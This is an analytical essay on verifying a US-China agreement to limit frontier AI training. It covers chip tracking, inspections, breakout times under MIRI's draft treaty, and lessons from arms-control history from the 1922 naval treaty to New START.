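Suppose a cheater needs a year to gain a lead that nobody can undo. If inspectors catch it after three months, its rival has nine months to protest, impose sanctions, restart its own projects or, at worst, attack. If the cheater needs only two months, inspectors who take three months find out too late.

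Secret and open cheating affect different parts of this inequality. A hidden project can make D long. A government that expels the inspectors and uses its declared chips for forbidden work is detected the same day, but it may have far more chips than any hidden site, which would make B short. The outcome then depends on how fast the other side responds. Slow detection can make cheating worthwhile even when nobody could break out, as shown by the longest tolerable lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

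### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely limit their weapons because they refuse inspections that would also reveal things unrelated to compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which the paper finds incomplete because a government can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.

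In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. In each period the watching state either offers a peaceful settlement or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state can secretly pay a cost k to try to arm, and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the first state admits inspectors. An agreement deters secret cheating if

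δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. S is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement, so it is also the largest reward for compliance that the watching state can offer. G is what the first state gains from arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. λ also appears on the left because a successful attempt becomes public at once.

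Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1 and S is 2. If G is 5, the watching state has to catch at least 31 percent of failed attempts in each period. If G is 7, it has to catch at least 56 percent (author's calculation).

These figures are the minimum transparency the agreement needs. There is also a maximum, because the more inspectors see, the better the watching state would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose that in both cases this point comes when inspections are intrusive enough to catch 40 percent of attempts. With the smaller prize, any level between 31 and 40 percent satisfies both states. With the larger one, no level does, because the first state has a reason to cheat below 56 percent and the watching state has a reason to attack above 40 percent.

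If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no ceiling and some agreement would always be possible. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would be true even if the cheater could arm quickly and the other side responded slowly. With perfect inspection, the watching state would be no worse off than if it had never signed. But that would do little to reassure a government that expects to lose everything if its rival breaks out. It would still want D + R to be shorter than B.

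Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost every visit it obstructed was to one of Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing the danger from inspections, which is more convincing evidence that he obstructed them to protect himself than public complaints would be.

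Coe and Vaynman find similar concerns in the Cold War and between the world wars, when Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. The trade-off was clearly not peculiar to Iraq. The arms races Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this doesn't mean the trade-off caused that spending.

### Known buildings, unknown work

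The trade-off between detection and secrecy is worst when a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one and takes place near other secrets, as in data centres. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states want to limit military competition without losing the civilian benefits. The same chips can run a permitted model for customers one week and train a forbidden one the next. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot see what it is computing. An inspector sent in to check may get close to model weights, training methods and security arrangements, all of which would be useful to a thief or saboteur.

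The United States would have mixed feelings about inspection. During the Cold War it tended to favour inspections because it thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against a more secretive rival. The same reasoning applies to China, but because the United States leads in AI, it also has more secrets to lose.

Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that they work reliably down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity.) Cooling equipment makes a building of that size stand out, but at a tenth of the size it looks like the equipment on a hospital or a supermarket. This limit comes from a single public analysis, in which software spotted every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four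 smaller ones, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Electricity records can help if utilities cooperate, though a factory or a cryptocurrency mine may draw the same steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images and electricity records reveal little to an attacker that it couldn't learn anyway, but they don't show what the chips are computing.

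Counting chips can reveal that some are missing even when nobody knows where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but its survey of large sites has matched only 15 percent of the total to particular buildings. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That would still be a very loose limit on the size of a hidden project.

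New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Governments could practise verification on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists checks such as asking buyers to return chips at short notice, or having an auditor direct a live video tour of a data centre, and suggests that such methods could later support an international agreement. Records of sales and locations show who has the chips but not what the owners do with them. A rival could also learn from these records how much computing power the leader has and where to find it.

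Inspectors on site can learn much more, because they can measure power use and network traffic and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which aim to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can insist that the operator switch the chips off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort. Site visits also create the most serious security risk, because they bring a rival's experts closest to what they might want to steal or sabotage.

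Features built into chips could replace some inspection visits. A chip might report its location, or stop working unless the authorities renewed its licence. A remote off switch would be a powerful enforcement tool, but whoever controlled it could also disable the chips of a leader that had kept its promises. Equipment outside the chips avoids some of these problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors using these fingerprints would still have to establish that the operator had described the work truthfully and that the rules allowed it.

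Whistleblowers could reveal a project that no camera has found. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests secure reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like the more than $2 billion that an American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers since 2010. He estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could interview many of them. But informants come forward when they choose, if at all. Most of Iraq's biological weapons programme was revealed only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. A government may also see paying its citizens for information as an attempt to recruit spies.

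### Embedded evaluators

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their companies. People with inside access can see things that satellites and chip counts would not reveal. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, drew on staffing records and data on unreleased models.

States could borrow the idea of letting a few people see a great deal on condition that they keep most of it to themselves. Coe and Vaynman suggest something similar to get around the trade-off, with a third party that inspects everything but tells the other side only whether the inspected state has complied. Both governments would have to trust the third party not to leak secrets or cover up violations. The CIA's infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows how difficult that is.

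The present arrangements would not reassure the Chinese government. The companies let the evaluators in voluntarily, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, which is the evidence a rival government would want to see. Evaluators inside a company also can't find a secret government project elsewhere.

The companies' arrangements are a better model for what each government could do at home. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes, and Washington and Beijing could each place inspectors with legal powers in their own AI companies. The two governments would then need a way to check each other's inspectors, and the companies' arrangements offer little guidance on that.

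### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) contains one of the most detailed plans for combining these methods. Its draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while leaving existing AI in use. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A Technical Body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country.

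The draft limits training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, after reviewing the code and data, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |

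The main ban's threshold is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility, though its owner could keep it. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. That looks optimistic, since the search for the smallest clusters is expected to take two years, according to an appendix to the draft. Governments would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally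 be unable to buy AI chips.

Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, because chips secure enough to monitor remotely may take two to five years to develop. A simpler measure is to slow the connections between chips. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections could prevent large-scale training without revealing many secrets.

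The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on chips. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher's later paper suggests a less revealing check, in which an AI system reads a company's code and reports only signs of forbidden research. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

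Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. But approval requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The draft bases this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has yet requested one under the convention.

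The draft partly offsets this veto by letting any party act alone. A party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. It would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, unless the matter was urgent. It would also have to explain its action publicly and stop once the danger passed, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action afterwards. A state could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and would remain a legitimate target if it resumed.

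A leader that fears sabotage would be reluctant to accept this design. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips in known places partly because that makes them easier to strike in a crisis. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, whereas Coe and Vaynman's ideal inspector would report only on compliance. An attacker could learn much more from a register of chips and regular access to the buildings than from a satellite photograph, although satellites can already find the largest data centres and China's would be exposed too. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and that verification could leak sensitive information. They accept both because they consider a race more dangerous.

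### How long a breach takes

Whether inspectors could enforce the ban in time depends on how quickly a given number of chips can reach 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the run takes

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years.

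The draft's own figures are 11.7 days and two years. Scher and colleagues assume the run uses half of the chips' capacity and does its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 perform twice as many operations a second. Together, these assumptions make the run about two and a half times as fast.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent use | Draft's estimate | When the draft expects to have found all such clusters |
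|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

By the draft's estimates, inspectors would find most clusters only shortly before those clusters could break the limit. A search that ran a few weeks late would be too late for clusters of 1,000 chips or more.

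Once the agreement was running, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could pass the limit in one to three days, while the draft gives a government five days to answer a complaint. The other side would still have time to respond, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they considered dangerous. If danger began at 10²⁶ operations, the hidden site would need about nine more months at 40 percent use. A site with 100,000 chips would need only 29 days in total (author's own calculation). Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that put the ban at 10²⁷ operations. That limit is easier to police because only very large sites could break it quickly, but it leaves a smaller margin before the danger level.

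A country that broke the agreement openly could move much faster. If it expelled the inspectors and used a million declared chips in a single run, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about three days (author's calculation). Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips and the factories that make them. A cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because running existing AI is so valuable.

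That choice looks riskier now than when they made it. In August 2025, they judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research by themselves. METR later studied Anthropic and tentatively attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. Scher and colleagues had warned that if models could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training. That would require more intrusive inspection, which would worsen the trade-off with security.

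### What better methods do to a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²² in three years. Sixteen unregistered chips could then train it in 67 days instead of five years. To keep the same protection, the Technical Body would have to lower the registration threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one (author's own calculation). Inspectors would then have to find individual chips, and satellites already struggle to find groups of a thousand.

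A fixed limit would also permit increasingly capable models. After three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. If AI doubled the pace of progress, this would take 18 months (author's own calculation). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

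The research ban would slow this down. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, what now takes a year would take at least ten, and the limits could last much longer.

But research is probably the hardest activity to inspect. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft leaves twice that many chips unregistered. Some of the most important ideas can be shown to work only in larger experiments, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Interviews and auditors can also help as long as people do most of the research. AI systems that do research would be much harder to track, because anyone with the files can copy them and the smaller ones run on ordinary computers. To find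 them, inspectors might have to examine privately owned machines, and few governments would let a rival do that.

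## When leading powers accepted arms limits and when they refused

Long before AI, governments had to decide whether to give up a lead in weapons. Some accepted limits and others avoided them, and six cases since 1922 show much of their reasoning. Five questions help to compare these cases with the choice facing Washington and Beijing: who was ahead, what the limit would have done to the lead, whether the other side could detect a breach, whether either side feared attack, and how each case ended.

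### A ratio for battleships

In 1921 Britain still had the world's largest navy, but the First World War had left it short of money, and the United States had begun a building programme that would make the American navy larger. Japan was third and planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. On 12 November the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop building capital ships (the largest warships), scrap a long list of them and keep their fleets to a fixed ratio.

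The treaty of February 1922 limited total capital ship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy each got 175,000. The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building a capital ship for ten years (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

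The ratio kept both leaders well ahead of Japan, but each gave something up to the other. Britain accepted equality with the United States, which was about to overtake it. The United States gave up the chance to outbuild everyone, and Hughes offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them unfinished. But it was doubtful that Congress would have kept paying for the race. Senator William Borah tried to cut battleship funding and introduced the resolution that led to the conference, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. President Warren Harding also wanted a success of his own, and he planned to declare a race if the other powers refused.

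Japan was harder to satisfy because its naval planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be about 50 percent larger than their own. If Japan had 70 percent of American tonnage, the American fleet would be 43 percent larger than Japan's, and at 60 percent it would be 67 percent larger. Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without forward bases, an American fleet would arrive weaker. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet. American negotiators had an unusual advantage because their code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables and could confirm what terms Japan would accept.

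The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Governments only had to tell each other when they authorised, started and completed a replacement ship, and how big it was. That was enough for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch. It was less effective at enforcing tonnage limits, and several Japanese cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed. But no country could have built a winning fleet in violation of the treaty before the others noticed.

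Competition moved to the ships that the treaty didn't limit in number. Over the next five years Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. A conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers in 1927, but one in London succeeded in 1930 with a compromise. The United States kept the right to a larger force of heavy cruisers but agreed not to complete the last of them until 1938. Japan would therefore have 72 percent of American strength in 1935, before falling back towards 60 percent.

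The compromise was bitterly unpopular in the Japanese navy. A gunman shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi weeks after he won its approval, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. In 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the 1922 treaty. It demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and its delegates walked out of a last conference in January 1936 when they didn't get it. Six weeks later rebellious soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had opposed the navy's spending plans (The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*). The walkout did not greatly alarm American and British leaders, because they expected to win the arms race that followed.

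### A monopoly and an offer

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, about nine of them, and didn't expect to keep its monopoly for long. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime research, had warned during the war that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They thought only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could protect the country from the larger bombs to come.

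The American proposal grew out of such thinking. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented it to a new UN commission on 14 June in a speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with mining, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

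The order of these steps protected the American lead. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States gave up its last bomb, its scientists would have known how to build another, while Soviet scientists would never have tested one. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out controls, so the United States would have taken the first risk by disarming before controls were in place.

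Soviet mines and laboratories lay inside a closed country, so only inspectors could have found a breach in time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United States learned that its nuclear monopoly had ended only when its aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test over the Pacific.

Both sides feared attack. The United States, the only state that had used the bomb, exploded two more at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 while it was still negotiating with Moscow. Soviet officials also saw inspection as legalized spying, a worry Coe and Vaynman find behind many failed agreements.

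The UN commission approved a version of the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, but it would have required the United States to give up very little until everyone else had complied. A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

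### Multiple warheads

The clearest case of a leader avoiding a limit is the United States and the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any when the two countries opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969.

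MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has to use all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500. If each carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and still have 333 left (author's own calculation). The United States and the Soviet Union would therefore both have been safer if neither had MIRVs, but in 1970 only the United States had any to give up.

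Each government proposed a ban that suited its own position. The Americans wanted to forbid testing and deployment, which would have stopped the Soviet programme before its first test. The Soviets wanted to forbid production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up technically while the Americans could not produce or deploy their missiles. The Americans also insisted on inspectors inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow was certain to reject.

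Accounts differ on who was to blame. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American talking points written when the agreement was signed, blame the Soviet counterproposals and the refusal of inspection. In a memoir passage quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalls Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. Dobrynin thought the demand for inspectors was a deliberate way to avoid a ban.

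The evidence favours Dobrynin, although he had his own side to defend. An advisory committee chaired by the former diplomat John McCloy told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on flight tests without sending inspectors. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2016) concludes that the administration mostly wanted to keep its freedom of action. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger adds that MIRVs were the only new offensive programme Congress had funded, that the Soviet missile force was growing fast, and that he and his colleagues doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones. He also says that Moscow ignored hints about discussing the subject.

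The interim agreement signed in May 1972 limited launchers but not warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, according to the Pentagon's official history by the OSD Historical Office, which attributes the gap to the American lead in technology. Washington could accept fewer missiles because each could carry more warheads.

That lead lasted about five years. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and had them in service by 1975, on missiles large enough to carry more warheads than the American ones. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a study by the historian Stephan Kieninger, argues that Nixon and Kissinger had hoped to restore American nuclear superiority but misjudged the speed of the Soviet programme. They ended up giving Moscow the chance to overtake the United States. Kissinger told reporters in late 1974 that he wished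 he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would be like. His regret is good evidence that the decision was short-sighted, but a leader deciding in 1970 would have had to predict Soviet progress, which American officials misjudged.

### Missile defences

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day as the interim agreement. It limited missile defences to a very low level, allowing each country two sites with 100 interceptors each. Two years later they cut this to one site each.

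Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had a lead in missile defence worth protecting. The Soviet Union had already built a defence around Moscow. The Americans had better radars and computers, but their system was so unpopular that it had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. Both governments also had reason to think that defences would make them less safe. A country with a good defence might strike first and hope to stop the few missiles its rival had left, so the rival would respond by building more missiles.

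Violations of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were relatively easy to see. A national missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build, and satellites can photograph them. The treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide its work from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. But the radar alone gave the Soviet Union no usable defence, so the United States could protest and wait.

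The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. By 2001 Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and President George W. Bush wanted a missile defence against smaller powers such as North Korea. The National Security Archive, an American research group, described his administration that autumn as determined to free itself of the treaty's strict limits. In December Bush gave six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. The United States had accepted the limits when the two countries were close to parity, and it dropped them when it was well ahead and had less to fear from Russia's response.

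### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, bans an entire class of weapons. The United States had a large and well-tested programme, but Nixon had already renounced it in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and could give weaker states a cheap way to kill on the same scale. A ban therefore helped preserve Washington's advantage in the weapons it relied on, while taking away one it didn't need. In this respect the convention resembles the promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

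Breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention were nearly impossible to detect. The convention lets states keep small amounts of dangerous agents for peaceful purposes such as vaccines, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its staff intend. The convention does not provide for inspections. States can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself.

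The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a study in 1994 showing that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

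Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989 from a defector, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Its size had been hidden for about fifteen years. The Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from the programme, because nuclear weapons still deterred it from using the biological weapons it had made. A state that hid an AI project for as long might gain much more.

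States later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence research. The companies' concerns mattered in this decision, as they might in a negotiation over AI laboratories. The convention remains in force without inspectors.

### The end of New START

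New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warhead limit was 74 percent below the 6,000 an earlier treaty permitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty kept the two countries level in long-range weapons. It didn't cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more, or China, which had roughly 600 warheads in 2025 but was adding to them quickly.

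Under New START, inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine, and the two countries stopped exchanging data. Washington still had a fairly good picture of Russia's forces from satellites and other intelligence sources. The State Department found no large-scale breach, though it judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024 (Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*).

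In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called it a bad deal that Russia was grossly violating and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, objected that the old treaty left out Russia's shorter-range weapons, which he called an "intolerable disadvantage", and did nothing about the growth of China's arsenal (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

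A limit that had seemed fair between two equals looked worse to Washington once China was catching up. China's ambassador for disarmament said China would not join negotiations at this stage and that the two largest powers must cut first. If all three had frozen their forces in 2026, China would have been left far behind.

Each side could expand quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and realistically another 400 to 500 to its submarines, while Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Both could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers, which would be the fastest option for the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that Russia could move first because it had never stopped deploying missiles with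 several warheads. Russia Matters quotes her as saying, "They can sprint away from us in an upload campaign." American land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, but many were built to carry several, and the US Air Force says it is ready to load more (The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*).

At first neither country appeared to do so. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament in February that Moscow would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. A senior American official said he knew of no such understanding between them. By May, however, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) was reporting that the United States, Britain and France had decided to increase their arsenals, partly because of concern about Russia.

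The November summit in Shenzhen changed little. Putin said that the leaders' declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the meeting could be a starting point but that there was no basis for saying formal talks would begin soon, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, notes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations in December. He wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they talk. A freeze would preserve the present ranking, and Beijing may refuse it for that reason alone.

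### The answers side by side

| Case | Who was ahead? | What would the limit have done to the lead? | Could the other side see a breach? | Did either side fear attack? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in ships, the United States in money | Kept both ahead of Japan | Yes for battleships, less well for tonnage | Yes, in the Pacific, and the freeze on bases reduced the danger | It held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
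| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, with a monopoly | Preserved it until controls worked | Only with inspectors | Both did | Moscow refused and tested a bomb in 1949 |
| MIRV ban, 1969–72 | The United States, by about five years | Mostly removed it, unless the ban stopped Soviet tests first | Yes for flight tests, no for production | Both did, and MIRVs made it worse | No ban, and the Soviet Union caught up |
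| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Neither by much | Little | Yes, by satellite | Both did, and the treaty helped | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The United States had a strong programme but gave it up first | Removed a lead it did not value | Hardly at all | Suspicion on both sides | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated for years |
| New START, expired 2026 | Neither in long-range weapons, with China behind but growing | Kept the two level and left China free | Yes, though less well after 2020 | Both did | It expired with no successor |

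### Patterns in the record

The leaders in these cases accepted limits when they would stay ahead, had little lead to lose, or did not much want the weapon. Only a limit on MIRVs would have required a leader to give up a large lead that it valued, and the leader avoided doing so. This fits the argument that a frontrunner in AI will resist a ceiling that lets its rival catch up. It also suggests that the same government might accept a ceiling that preserves its lead, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

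But followers tend to object to limits that suit the leader. Japan accepted an inferior naval ratio in 1922 and rejected it in 1934, the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, and China won't discuss a ceiling while its nuclear arsenal is so much smaller. When a follower did agree to stay behind, the leader had given it something in exchange. Japan accepted fewer ships, but the freeze on Pacific bases made it safer from attack. An American offer that preserved the US lead in AI would probably need to give China something similar.

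The ability to detect violations seems to have mattered more to whether states kept a limit than to whether they signed one. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention although nobody could verify compliance, and one of them broke it almost immediately. The naval treaty had no inspectors either, but governments could count each other's battleships, and they mostly complied. Demanding inspections can also be a way to refuse a limit. In the MIRV talks, the United States demanded inspectors that a test ban didn't need. A frontrunner that didn't want a limit on AI could easily demand access it knew its rival would refuse.

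Fear of attack helped to produce the agreements of 1922 and 1972, because the limits made a successful attack less likely, but in 1946 it made each side unwilling to act first. The leading power in the six cases never turned down a limit because it expected its rival to attack its weapons programme whether or not it signed. That argument for refusing may still be right about AI, but these cases offer no clear precedent for it.

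### How much six cases can show

These six cases are famous and were not chosen at random. Even four yes-or-no questions about a case allow 16 combinations of answers, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Three of the cases also date from 1972 and involve the same two governments, so they are far from independent.

Other treaties fit this pattern less well. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so the side with more missiles gave up more. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and a lighter military burden, which explains the larger Soviet cuts better than any calculation about who was ahead.

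The answers also depend on how one measures a lead. In 1922 Britain had more ships than the United States but less capacity to build them. The same problem arises with AI, where the American lead is some months in models and perhaps many years in chips. Someone who knows how a case ended can easily choose the measure that explains the result.

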